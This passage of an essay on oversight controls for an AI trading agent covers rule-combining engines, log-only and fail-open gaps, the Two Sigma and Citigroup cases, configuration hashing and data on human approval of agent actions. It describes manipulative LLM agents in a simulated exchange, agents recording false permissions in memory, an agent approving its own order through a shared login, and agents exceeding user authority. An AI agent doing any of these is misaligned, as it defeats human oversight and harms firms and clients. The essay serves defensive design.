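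Later findings on pre-trade controls are better. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that breached a control could not leave the firm's gateway. In some cases, however, nobody had clearly defined who owned the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand well how the controls worked. Those conditions make a units mistake more likely, because such mistakes arise between the team that writes the rule and the team that supplies the data. The FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026) still lists algorithmic trading controls among the key areas in its November update.

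### How rules combine

Even when a rule matches the order and returns the right result, another rule can override it. Suppose one rule permits the agent to buy shares and another rejects unapproved orders above $250,000. The outcome for the $320,000 order depends on how the engine combines these rules, and three current designs combine them differently.

| Design | How it combines rules | The $320,000 order |
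|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Any matching prohibition wins, whatever the order of the rules | Denied |
| Chainlink | Rules run in sequence, and the first "allow" or "reject" is final | Allowed if the permission runs first and returns "allow"; rejected if the limit runs first |
| AESP | Any one policy that passes all its checks approves the action | Approved if the general permission has a limit of at least $320,000 |

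In Chainlink's system, a rule returns "reject", "allow" or "continue", and "continue" passes the decision to the next rule. A firm might start with a rule that returns "allow" for administrators, so that they can act in an emergency. If someone later runs the trading agent under an administrator's account, the engine will never evaluate the $250,000 rule for it. The documentation warns about this and recommends using "allow" sparingly. If every rule returns "continue", the engine applies a default result, which the firm can set to "allow" or "reject".

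AESP runs up to eight checks for each policy, including the amount, the time of day, the recipient and the remaining budget. If a check fails, the engine moves on to the agent's next policy, and the payment goes to a human only if no policy approves it. A failed check therefore means only that one policy does not approve the payment, and it does not count against the payment when the engine evaluates the other policies.

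This means an action can skip a review required under one policy by passing another. Suppose the firm's standing policy has a $250,000 limit, and someone adds a temporary policy with a $1 million limit for a week of heavy rebalancing. During that week, the $320,000 order fails the first policy, passes the second and goes through automatically. AESP also lets an owner require human review of the first payment an agent makes under a policy. If another policy covers the same payment without that requirement, the agent can make it without review.

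Wang chose this behaviour deliberately. Each policy grants the agent one specific ability, such as paying a given supplier up to a given amount, and an agent with several policies has all of those abilities. Wang acknowledges that the most permissive matching policy decides the outcome, and makes the owner responsible for avoiding overly broad policies. The owner must also authorise changes that broaden an agent's permissions, with a fingerprint or face scan for the most serious, such as a higher spending limit. This is a sensible defence against changes made without the owner's knowledge, but it does less for an owner who approves the temporary policy without realising that it also overrides the standing one.

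For a mandatory review, it is safer if a prohibition always overrides any permission, because nobody can then cancel the prohibition by adding a permission elsewhere. In Cedar, however, the engine skips a prohibition if evaluating it causes an error.

### Verdicts that hold nothing

Many engines can evaluate rules on real traffic without enforcing them, so staff can see what a new rule would block. This helps when introducing a rule, but the firm has to remember to switch enforcement on.

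AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a policy engine for agents with two separate settings. Each policy is set to `ACTIVE` or `LOG_ONLY`, and the connection between the engine and the gateway that passes on the agent's tool calls is set to `ENFORCE` or `LOG_ONLY`. A policy can block a call only if the policy is set to `ACTIVE` and the connection is set to `ENFORCE`, so it is easy to leave enforcement off by mistake. If someone tests the engine with the connection in `LOG_ONLY` and then switches every policy to `ACTIVE` without changing the connection, the engine will log a "deny" decision for an order and the gateway will still pass the order on.

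An example in the documentation lists a policy with the status `ACTIVE` and the enforcement mode `LOG_ONLY`. A reader who looks only at the status will think the rule is in force. Both switches are set to enforce by default, so someone must have chosen log-only mode. That might happen during an incident, since AWS lets staff move an active policy back to log-only.

AWS counts the requests on which a log-only policy would have changed the decision. If the count stays at zero, enforcing the policy will not block current traffic. But the count also stays at zero when a rule cannot trigger, such as one that compares 320 with 250,000. Before relying on the count, staff need to send at least one test order that the rule should catch.

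Other systems include a verdict that labels a request without stopping it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, built a simulated cryptocurrency exchange with ten language-model agents and gave some of them manipulative roles, such as promoting a token and then selling it to the others. In half of the runs, a wallet policy examined each financial request before it reached the exchange and returned "allow", "flag" or "block". Only "block" withheld the request, while "flag" recorded a sign of risk and let it through.

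The policy classified 2,878 requests as possible misconduct. It blocked 503 of them, flagged 2,109 and allowed 266, so more than four in five could proceed to the exchange. The records do not show how many of these the exchange carried out.

A flag that does not hold a request can let through an action that the policy has repeatedly blocked. In one sequence, an agent that had created a token tried to sell it in four successive rounds. The policy blocked all four attempts, and the agent's balance stayed at 35 million tokens. In the next round, the policy flagged the same type of request instead of blocking it, and by the end of the round the balance was zero. Li and colleagues do not attribute the change to that one request, because their records do not link individual requests to balances. The policy's judge was a language model with limited information about the other agents, so a stronger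 judge might have blocked the fifth attempt too.

A trading firm can accidentally create an approval rule that flags orders without stopping them. Suppose the policy engine originally returned only "allow" or "deny", and the developers programmed the enforcement point to block an order on "deny" and send it otherwise. Compliance staff then add a rule that returns "require approval". The enforcement point does not recognise the new verdict, so it sends the order. If the developers had programmed it to send orders only on "allow", it would have stopped the order.

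### Fail open and fail closed

Sometimes the engine crashes or times out and returns no verdict. The enforcement point can then fail open, sending the order anyway, or fail closed, blocking it. If the developers did not choose between these, the software's default applies.

If the system fails open, a required review applies only while the policy engine is working properly. The engine may well be slowest when trading is heaviest, which is also when a faulty agent can do the most damage. Knight's risk monitor, for example, fell behind in heavy trading.

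Errors inside a single rule raise the same choice on a smaller scale. Cedar's designers considered denying every request whenever any rule produced an error, but decided against it because an application that worked well with 100 rules might suddenly refuse everything after a mistake in the 101st. As of version 4.11.0, Cedar can only handle such errors by skipping the rule. Skipping a permission can block a request that should be allowed, while skipping a prohibition can allow a request that should be blocked.

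The designers' worry is reasonable, and a firm can address it without giving up the review. Along with its decision, Cedar reports which rules produced errors, and the application can act on that information. The enforcement point can hold an order if the large-order rule produced an error and ignore errors in unrelated rules. A mistake in the 101st policy then affects only what that policy covers.

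The more serious objection to failing closed is that blocking an order can itself cause a loss, especially in a fast market. Suppose the firm holds 4,000 shares that it bought at $80, and the agent tries to sell them when the price drops to $70. The sale is worth $280,000, so it needs approval, but the engine is down and the enforcement point blocks the order. The firm is left holding the shares and loses another $4,000 for every further dollar the price drops.

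The usual reply is that risk-reducing actions can have their own rule, simple enough for the enforcement point to apply without the engine. Cancelling untraded orders is the clearest case. UK rules already require algorithmic trading firms to have a kill switch that withdraws such orders immediately, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. Making that switch depend on the policy engine would make little sense. The rule could also let the firm sell shares it already holds.

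Such an exception needs limits. It need not cover new purchases, which can wait until the engine is back. If the firm holds 4,000 shares and the agent proposes two sales of 4,000, each is within the holding when proposed, but together they would leave the firm 4,000 shares short. The enforcement point therefore has to subtract pending sales from the holding, much as AESP reserves part of an agent's budget when it approves a payment. It also needs a record of holdings that remains available when the engine is down. A sale may not reduce risk if the shares protect the firm against a loss on another position. A sale can also disrupt the market, as the Qualys order did, so the exception should limit the size and price of the sales it allows.

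## Changes that take effect without the required approval

A firm can check every order correctly and still fail to control changes to the agent that proposes them. Suppose a risk committee approves the agent's code, but an employee can later edit its prompt or settings without asking anyone. After an edit, the agent may behave quite differently from the version the committee approved, even though its code is the same.

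The investment firm Two Sigma, which uses computer models to forecast securities prices and trades on the forecasts, had a gap of this kind for more than four years. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) settled charges against two of the firm's companies, Two Sigma Investments and Two Sigma Advisers, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Code in the Jar, parameters in celFS

A Two Sigma model consisted of numbers, called parameters, and code that used them to calculate a forecast. According to the SEC's order, the firm kept model code in a protected store called the Jar, but it kept some models' parameters in a database called celFS, which many employees could change.

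Two Sigma also had procedures for approving models and changes to them. Larger changes went through a procedure called PAM and smaller ones through a lighter version, Mini-PAM. But anyone with write access to celFS could alter a live model without going through either.

One parameter controlled "decorrelation". A firm that combines forecasts from many models gains little from a new model that repeats the others, so it can subtract whatever the others already predict. In a simplified form,

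forecast = r − d × c

where r is the model's raw forecast, c is the part that the other models already supply, and d is the decorrelation parameter. Suppose the raw forecast is that a share will rise by 1.0%, and the other models already supply 0.8 points of that. With d set to 1, the new model contributes 0.2 points, and the combined forecast is 1.0%. If someone sets d to 0, the model contributes the full 1.0 points and the combined forecast becomes 1.8%. The firm has counted most of the prediction twice, and will probably buy too much of the share.

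Two Sigma's real calculation was no doubt more complicated, but the effect of a zero was similar. The reviewers had approved a model that added something new, and the firm was now trading on one that largely repeated its other models. Comparing the code in the Jar with the approved code would have shown no difference.

### From the first warning to discovery

Two Sigma's employees had recognised the vulnerability by March 2019, and it came up several times over the next few years. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* quotes a senior engineer who wrote in January 2022 that it was "dangerous to allow this" and added that efforts were under way to restrict write access to the data engineering team. By then, an employee who designed models had been making unauthorised changes for about two months.

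In May 2022 another employee accidentally overwrote the parameters of several models. Staff reversed the changes before the market opened, so the mistake did no harm, but it finally prompted Two Sigma to act. In June the firm limited write access to certain engineers and required everyone else to submit a written request, or ticket. The engineers made the requested changes without reviewing them, and the unauthorised changes continued for another 14 months.

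Two Sigma discovered the problem in August 2023. Since November 2021, the modeler had changed the decorrelation parameters of 14 live models, which led the firm to make trades for its clients that it would not otherwise have made. As a result, some funds and accounts performed better by more than $400 million in total, and others performed worse by about $165 million.

Since the gains were larger than the losses, the firm's overall results gave little reason for suspicion. A model that doubles up on an existing forecast makes more money whenever that forecast is right, so good performance can't show that the firm is using the model that reviewers approved.

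Two Sigma voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts, and each of the two companies paid a $45 million penalty. The $90 million in penalties also covered a separate breach of whistleblower protections in agreements with departing staff.

Unlike Knight's reviewers, Two Sigma's staff had noticed the gap and reported it. Sanjay Wadhwa, then acting head of enforcement at the SEC, said that "doing nothing for years is not the answer". When Two Sigma acted, it fixed the cause of the latest accident, much as Knight had done after its test data reached the market in 2011. The new restriction made a careless overwrite less likely, but a modeler could still get an unapproved change into a live model by asking for it.

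### The charges against the modeler

The settlement was between the SEC and Two Sigma, so its findings do not bind the modeler, Jian Wu, a former senior vice president at the firm. The SEC and federal prosecutors separately charged Wu in September 2025, and his own case remains unresolved.

In the civil complaint summarised in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that Wu secretly manipulated at least 14 models, which made them effectively copy other models' forecasts, and told Two Sigma that their forecasts were unique. The SEC says he did this to obtain millions of dollars in performance pay.

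The criminal indictment has one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the inflated pay for one year was about $23 million, and that Wu made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones when the firm uncovered the scheme. The office stresses that these are only allegations.

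In a court filing in December 2023, before he was charged, Wu denied responsibility for the losses and blamed "abysmally weak controls", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). He also said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. Prosecutors called him a fugitive when they announced the indictment, and West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reported later that month that his whereabouts were unknown. By early December 2026, there had been no public report of an arrest, plea or judgment.

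The controls were weak whatever Wu intended, which a court may have to decide. The employee who overwrote several models in May 2022 did so by accident, through the same open database. If Wu is right that colleagues routinely changed their models without approval, unapproved changes affected more than 14 models.

### Why the tickets were not reviews

The SEC criticised Two Sigma's written procedures because they had no way to check that changes requiring approval had received it. The database accepted a new value whether or not anyone had approved it. PAM and Mini-PAM therefore worked only if the person making the change remembered and chose to use them.

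The ticket system brought in a second person and recorded who had asked for a change, which helps an investigator afterwards. But the engineer's task was to carry out the request, and nobody was assigned to decide whether the firm should make the change.

Suppose a ticket asks an engineer to set a model's decorrelation parameter to 0. The engineer can confirm that the model exists, that the request comes from its designer, and that 0 is a valid number. The change passes all these checks, but none of them covers how it will affect clients' portfolios. The engineer may not know enough to assess that effect, and may reasonably assume that the designer has already obtained approval.

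An auditor could easily mistake this for a working control, because each change has a ticket, each ticket has two names on it, and the dates match. The auditor can find the fault only by asking what the second person was supposed to decide.

Adding a box for an approval number would help a little, but a modeler could enter the number from an earlier change's approval. To ensure that the change on the ticket was actually reviewed, the software that writes to the database has to look for an approval of that specific model, parameter and value, and reject the change if there is none.

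### The parts of an agent that can change

An AI agent has more parts like celFS than a conventional trading model does, because much of what controls its behaviour is outside its code. Each of these changes to the trading agent could leave its code untouched:

| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Someone deletes "keep each holding below 5% of the portfolio" | The agent builds up much larger positions |
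| Tool permissions | Someone replaces a read-only broker credential with one that can trade | An agent meant only for research can place orders |
| Memory | The agent stores a note that the risk officer is happy with purchases of a certain share | Later runs treat the note as permission |
| Model version | The provider moves the name "latest" to a new model | The same prompt leads to different trades |
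| Policy files | Someone adds a zero to the $250,000 threshold | Orders worth up to $2.5 million need no approval |

Staff may not think of some of these as system changes. A prompt is ordinary text, so editing it can seem more like correcting a document than altering software. *KYA* (2026), which describes a system for tracking agents and their settings, notes that a one-line prompt edit changes how an agent behaves without leaving a trace in tools that monitor only its behaviour.

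Current tools cover only some of these parts. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) compares several families of tools and finds that agent frameworks keep versions of selected items, such as prompts or workflows, but not of the complete configuration. *Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends that financial institutions treat every prompt edit as a model change that needs validation, and suspend an agent whenever its current prompt differs from the registered one. This is a good rule for prompts, but a firm that checked only prompts would still miss a new tool permission, just as protecting the Jar did not protect celFS.

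Memory is harder to control because the agent keeps changing it. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested the effect of feeding lines from an agent's own action log back into the history used to write its memory. Over three rounds, the component that writes the memory created 171 records of permissions based only on those lines. It created four when neutral text replaced the log lines.

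The false permissions raised the rate of unauthorised actions by less than three percentage points, and the finance tasks showed no effect. The drop in legitimate actions was larger, with their rate falling 14.3 points below the control's. A trading firm need not take even this small risk, because its enforcement point can check its own records for the officer's approval and ignore any approval the agent remembers.

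Nobody can review every note an agent writes, so limiting what the notes can affect is more practical. The same applies when an agent rewrites its own strategy. For example, *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading agent that may revise its trading rules but never its own level of authority.

### Binding an approval to the whole configuration

A firm can close these gaps by approving one exact configuration and preventing the agent from running in any other. The method relies on a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different hash. For the trading agent, the process could work like this:

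1. The developers list everything that can change what the agent does. This includes the code, parameters, prompt, model version, tools and their permissions, starting memory, policy files, and the setting that determines whether the enforcement point blocks orders or only logs them.
2. Software hashes each item, writes the names and hashes into a single list in a fixed order, and hashes the list. The result identifies the whole configuration. Suppose it begins with 7c1e.
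3. A reviewer examines what has changed since the last approved version and approves 7c1e. The approval record contains the hash and the reviewer's name, and the system does not accept an approval from the person who proposed the change.
4. When the agent starts, a program called a loader calculates the hash again from the files it is about to use. If someone has changed one parameter to 0, the result might begin with b042. The loader finds no approval for b042 and refuses to start the agent.
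5. The agent runs from the copy that the loader checked. If it went back to a shared database for its parameters, someone could change them a minute after the check.
6. The enforcement point adds the hash to each decision record, so that an investigator can see which configuration proposed which order.

A hash shows a reviewer that something has changed but not what. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes recording an agent's tools, memory, level of autonomy and approval requirements in separate, standard fields, and reports that software can use these to pick out risky changes between versions. A reviewer is much less likely to miss a change from "approval required: yes" to "approval required: no" in such a field than in a long settings file.

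The loader has to be the only way to start an agent that can trade. If an employee can start a copy by hand and connect it to the broker, they can skip the check. One solution is to store the broker credential outside the agent's files and have the loader release it to the order-sending component only after finding an approval. Employees who propose changes must also not be able to edit the loader or the approval records. Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor apply to the loader too, and it is at least small enough to test thoroughly.

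The check covers only what the firm has included in the hash, which can easily be less than the firm thinks. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that checks an agent's model, tools and prompt before each run and refuses to start the agent if anything differs. It hashes the prompt but appears to identify each tool by its module and function names. If so, someone could rewrite the function under the same name and the check would pass. The system also does not recheck agents that receive the request later, so if the trading agent passes work to a second agent, that agent needs its own check.

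A firm cannot hash everything that might change. If it uses a model over the internet, it does not have the model's files and can record only the version name the provider reports. Choosing a fixed, dated version instead of "latest" helps, provided that the provider does not change that version. *KYA* hashes 18 fields, including the prompt, tools and access level, but explicitly excludes changes to the provider's model, the systems the tools connect to, and the documents the agent searches. The firm can detect those changes only by watching how the agent behaves.

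The same method could have helped Knight. If Knight had approved the new version for 1 August and withdrawn its approval of the old one, a loader on the server that the technician missed would not have started the old code. The withdrawal is necessary because a loader starts any version with a valid approval. It also matters when staff undo a change in a hurry, as Knight's did when they went back to code that still contained Power Peg.

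### Reviewing small changes quickly

Researchers may adjust a model's parameters several times a day. If a committee had to meet each time, it would either halt their work or start approving changes without reading them.

Two Sigma's own procedures suggest a way around this, since they matched the level of review to the size of the change. A loader can work with such a system by checking that each configuration has an approval of the right level, however long the review took. Two Sigma already had a quick review for small changes, but it had no check that either the quick or the full review had taken place.

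"Size" has to mean the size of the effect. Setting a decorrelation parameter to 0 changes a single number, and it would look trivial to anyone who counted edited lines. The firm can measure the effect by running the old and new configurations on the same recent market data and comparing the orders they propose. It might then set levels such as these:

| Difference in the value of proposed orders | Required review |
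|---|---|
| Below 1% | Automatic approval if all tests pass |
| 1% to 10% | One qualified colleague |
| Above 10%, or any change to permissions, approval rules or policy files | Risk committee |

Software should work out the level, because people who propose changes tend to see them as small. It should also compare each new version with the last one that a person reviewed. Otherwise, 20 successive changes of 0.9% could add up to 18% without anyone reviewing them.

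This comparison works less well for prompts. A language model may propose different orders when given the same prompt twice, so the firm has to repeat the comparison many times to separate the effect of an edit from chance. Recent data may also not include the situation the edit affects. If someone deletes an instruction about what to do in a market crash, a test on data from a calm month will show no difference. A person should therefore read every change to the prompt, which need not take long for a one-sentence edit.

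For parameters that change often, reviewers can approve a range instead of a single value. For example, they might allow a decorrelation parameter to vary between 0.8 and 1.0. The hash then covers the range, and the loader or the model's software checks that each new value falls within it. Researchers can adjust the parameter freely within those limits, but changing it to 0 requires a new approval.

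A firm can also respond to an emergency without waiting for a review if it has already approved a restricted configuration, in which the agent can only cancel orders and reduce positions. Staff can switch to that configuration immediately and review the permanent repair afterwards.

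## How an approval step holds an action, and how it fails

When the trading agent proposes to buy 4,000 shares at $80, the policy engine returns "require approval", and the order has to wait for the risk officer even if the agent's configuration has already been approved. The approval step, which is part of the execution path, must keep the order from the broker until the officer decides. If the officer approves the order, the step must send it once and unchanged.

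### The states of a held order

An approval step is easier to get right if its software keeps every order in exactly one state and records every change of state.

| State | What the software stores when the order enters it |
|---|---|
| Proposed | The complete order, a unique identifier, the agent that proposed it and the person the agent is working for |
| Held | The engine's verdict, the rule version and a deadline for the decision |
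| Shown | Who received the order, when, and which details appeared on the screen |
| Approved or rejected | The decision, the verified identity of the person who made it, the time, and when an approval expires |
| Rechecked | The result of a second check against current prices, holdings and limits |
| Executed | A mark that the approval is used up, and the broker's confirmation |

A rejected order stops there, and the agent has to propose a new one. The software must keep these records in a database, not just in working memory. Otherwise a crash can erase the hold while a copy of the order survives elsewhere, such as in a retry worker's queue, and the worker may then send it.

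If the officer is at lunch when the deadline passes, the software needs a rule for what happens next. Developers who want to keep work moving may let the order through, but then it goes ahead after ten minutes without anyone's approval. Rejecting the order, or passing it to a deputy with the same authority, is safer.

Without a deadline, a reviewer can approve an action that no longer makes sense. According to LangChain, which makes the agent framework LangGraph, a paused LangGraph program waits indefinitely for a response. An officer clearing a queue the next morning could therefore approve yesterday's purchase. If the shares opened at $60 after terrible overnight results, the order with a limit of $80 would fill at once, even though the reason for buying may have disappeared.

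The software also has to prevent people from approving their own requests. Suppose the risk officer sometimes trades, and asks the agent to build up a position. The agent's order then goes to the same officer for approval. If the officer approves it, the record will contain two names, the agent's and the officer's, even though one person both requested and approved the purchase. To prevent this, the software needs to store the name of the person the agent is working for and refuse that person's approval. The agent could also approve its own order if it can use the officer's login, for example through a shared browser session, because the software cannot tell the agent's click on "approve" from the officer's.

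### Approving one order and no other

European law has a good answer to a similar problem in online payments. FIDO Alliance's *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020) describes "dynamic linking", a requirement of the EU payments directive PSD2. The payer must see the amount and the payee throughout the payment, and the authorisation must be specific to those details. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a security guide for developers, calls the same idea "What You See Is What You Sign".

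For the $320,000 order, the approval record might contain:

- **Order 5519:** buy 4,000 shares of the named company at no more than $80 each, valid today only
- **Agent configuration:** 7c1e
- **Approved by:** the risk officer, at 10:05
- **Expires:** 10:20
- **Uses:** one

Before releasing the order, the enforcement point compares it with this record. If the agent has since raised the quantity to 4,500 shares, the order is worth $360,000 and has no matching approval. If the software had stored only "order 5519: approved" and had let the agent edit a held order, the larger purchase would have gone through on the officer's approval of the smaller one.

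When prices move every second, the officer can approve a limit instead of a single value, as the record above does with "no more than $80". If the price drops to $79.50, the approval still holds, and if it rises to $81, the order will not fill. A limit also works for quantity, provided that the software subtracts each purchase from the approved total. Otherwise, an approval for "up to 4,000 shares" could allow four separate purchases of 4,000.

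Facts that the officer relied on can change even if the order does not. Suppose the firm has $500,000 in cash and the officer approves two purchases of $320,000 a few minutes apart. The firm could afford each one when it was approved, but together they cost $640,000. The enforcement point therefore has to run its checks again just before release and count money it has already committed to other orders. The officer's approval satisfies the review requirement, but every other limit should still apply.

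The last step is to send the order exactly once, but a crash can prevent this. If the software crashes after sending the order but before marking the approval as used, it may send the order again after restarting. If it marks the approval first and then crashes, the order may never go out. The usual solution is to mark the approval first and include the unique identifier with the order. After a crash, the software checks whether the broker already has order 5519 and sends it only if the broker doesn't. A broker that rejects repeated identifiers adds a second safeguard.

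Pausing for approval can itself cause duplicate actions. LangChain warns that when a LangGraph program resumes after a pause, it restarts the current block of code from the beginning, so anything before the pause runs again. Suppose one block buys the euros needed for a purchase, then pauses for the officer to approve the purchase. When the officer approves, the program buys the euros a second time. Developers can avoid this by putting the currency purchase in a separate block or after the pause.

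### Hard blocks, soft blocks and Citigroup

Many trading systems have hard blocks, which stop an order without letting the trader override them, and soft blocks, which show a warning the trader can override. A required approval falls between the two, because only someone other than the person who entered the order can release it.

Citigroup's London trading business, Citigroup Global Markets Limited, relied heavily on soft blocks on 2 May 2022, when a trader accidentally entered a $444 billion sale. The FCA and the PRA both fined the firm and published detailed accounts in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

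The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, to offset part of a client's trade. The order system had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the value, but in a field that was wrong that morning. The field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was unavailable, so the system used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total.

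At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling down. According to the PRA, 65 of them concerned hard blocks and the rest soft blocks. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling through the list. One of the soft blocks covered this mistake, since it applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. But it also lacked the price data, so it produced only a warning, at the bottom of the list, that the system could not find the total value.

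The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth a total of $248 billion. They applied limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares to each order separately, so the other 291 orders, averaging more than $670 million each, passed. A second pop-up then correctly displayed the total for those orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended, and the trader clicked "OK".

The orders went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's algorithmic trading system. It did not accept seven, and began to sell the remaining $189 billion of shares in small pieces meant to last all day. Automatic controls suspended 242 orders after they had started trading. The trader noticed a rapidly growing position in a separate risk system at 09:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 09:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries. An index of European shares fell by just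 over 4% within five minutes after the selling began, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

A hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, but the firm had never introduced it in London. The FCA called the block the primary control against such mistakes. Citigroup added it in London 11 days after the accident and cut the limit for each order from $2 billion to $250 million.

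Yet a hard block would not have caught a smaller mistake. If the trader had entered ten times the intended amount, the basket would have been worth $580 million, far below New York's limit. For baskets between $100 million and $4 billion, the firm would still have depended on whoever made the mistake to notice it. Requiring a second person's approval is most useful in that range, where an order is unusual but may well be legitimate.

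The pop-ups had also lost much of their value as warnings. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed one during an incident that caused only a minor loss, and later said that traders often saw it because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that nobody monitored whether overrides of soft blocks in the European order systems were appropriate. A log of overrides would have been easy to interpret, because if traders override nearly every warning, either the limits are too low or the traders are not reading the warnings.

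### Three failures with different repairs

Citigroup's records contain three separate failures that an accident report might describe only as "human oversight failed", and fixing one would not fix the others.

In some cases nobody requested a review. The PRA found that between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes to a size limit in CitiQuote, which sends price quotes to clients. The firm's policy required a risk committee to approve such changes, but the traders did not know this, and the software did not require an approval. Training might have helped, but making the software block any change without a recorded approval is more reliable.

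In other cases the system requested a review but did not wait for it. Each of the 284 orders produced an alert when it entered CitiSmart because it was worth more than $25 million. The alerts appeared on a monitoring screen while the orders went ahead. The team that normally watched the screen was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on the alerts. When the market fell, that desk phoned other traders and searched the news for an explanation. More staff might have shortened the accident, but the shares would still have been on sale while someone read the alerts unless CitiSmart had held the orders.

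Finally, a person can approve an action without examining it, as the trader did with both pop-ups. Connecting another component would not help here, because the software already showed a prompt and held the action until the person responded. A fix has to change what the person sees, how often they have to decide, or who decides.

The decision record can distinguish these cases if it contains enough timestamps. If it shows no approval request, the software never sent one. If the order went to the broker before the decision, the software did not hold it for approval. If the request, decision and release happened in that order, the approval step worked, and any remaining doubt is about the review itself. A decision one second after the request strongly suggests that nobody read it, but a decision after ten minutes could mean that the reviewer thought carefully or was doing something else.

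### How often people catch a dangerous action

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission before running most commands. In "auto mode", a language model checks commands instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this check with human approval, and provides unusually direct evidence of how carefully people review an agent's actions.

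Users approved 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. That rate alone does not show carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were safe. Testing whether users notice dangerous commands requires knowing which commands are dangerous.

Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded the tester's answer and never ran the command. Testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

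The automated check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers rejected only six that the automated check allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. For commands of this kind, a human review of every action would have added almost nothing to the automated check.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The most natural explanation is that they became less careful as sessions went on, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue" in an earlier post. Careless testers may also be overrepresented in the later figure, because people who click quickly get through more prompts.

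The study probably underestimates how careful people are with their own work. The testers used a test environment, so a destructive command would have done them no harm. A risk officer who must answer for a $320,000 loss has more reason to read before approving. But low stakes can't fully explain careless approvals, since Citigroup's trader approved a sale with real money even though the second pop-up displayed its total of about $196 billion.

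The 89% figure applies only to commands that are dangerous on their face. It is harder to catch an action that is wrong only because the user didn't authorise it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted the user as having consented, for instance because the user had approved a similar action before. Relying on that earlier approval is the same fault as using approval for 4,000 shares to place an order for 4,500.

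An outside test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a much worse result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios that varied in how much damage an action could do, among other things. Auto mode stopped 27 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority and missed the other 81%. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows certain actions, such as editing files within a project, without consulting it. The classifier missed about 70% of those that did reach it. Anthropic has since improved auto mode, but the result is a reason not to treat 89% as its success rate on every kind of action.

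### The case for fewer reviews

These figures support the argument that requiring a person to approve every action is weak oversight. A person who sees hundreds of harmless requests comes to expect that the next will be harmless too. Each request also covers only a small step, which may look reasonable even if the plan behind it is not. And an agent can work much faster than anyone can read. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once agents run for hours or several run at once.

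Too many requests can also lead people to drop the review altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. If a firm required approval for every order, traders could press for exemptions, and after a few months the firm might have less review than if it had started with a sensible threshold.

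These findings are evidence against frequent, poorly informed reviews, not against human judgment as such. When Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval instead of a single command, users rejected 39% of the plans. This shows that people will read a request and refuse it when it concerns something they understand and care about. The figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they caught, since a user may reject a plan merely for being clumsy.

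A person may also know things that the rules don't cover. The policy engine can calculate that an order is worth $320,000, but the risk officer may have heard that morning that the firm is about to leave that industry, or may recognise that the agent is buying because of a rumour the company has just denied. Someone could add rules for these cases afterwards, but they wouldn't cover the next unexpected one. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes changes to live systems, and recommends that users review those changes personally.

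Overall, the evidence favours automated checks on every action, with human review for the few that need judgment. If the trading agent places 400 orders in an eight-hour day and the officer must approve them all, the officer has 72 seconds for each and no time for other work. If the $250,000 rule holds four of them, the officer can spend ten minutes on each, or 40 minutes in total. The other 396 orders still need hard limits on price, size and total exposure, because nobody will review them individually.

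The officer also needs the right information. For each held order, the screen could display:

- the total value, which the enforcement point calculates from the stored order
- how this compares with the agent's usual orders
- the position the firm would have afterwards
- the rule that held the order

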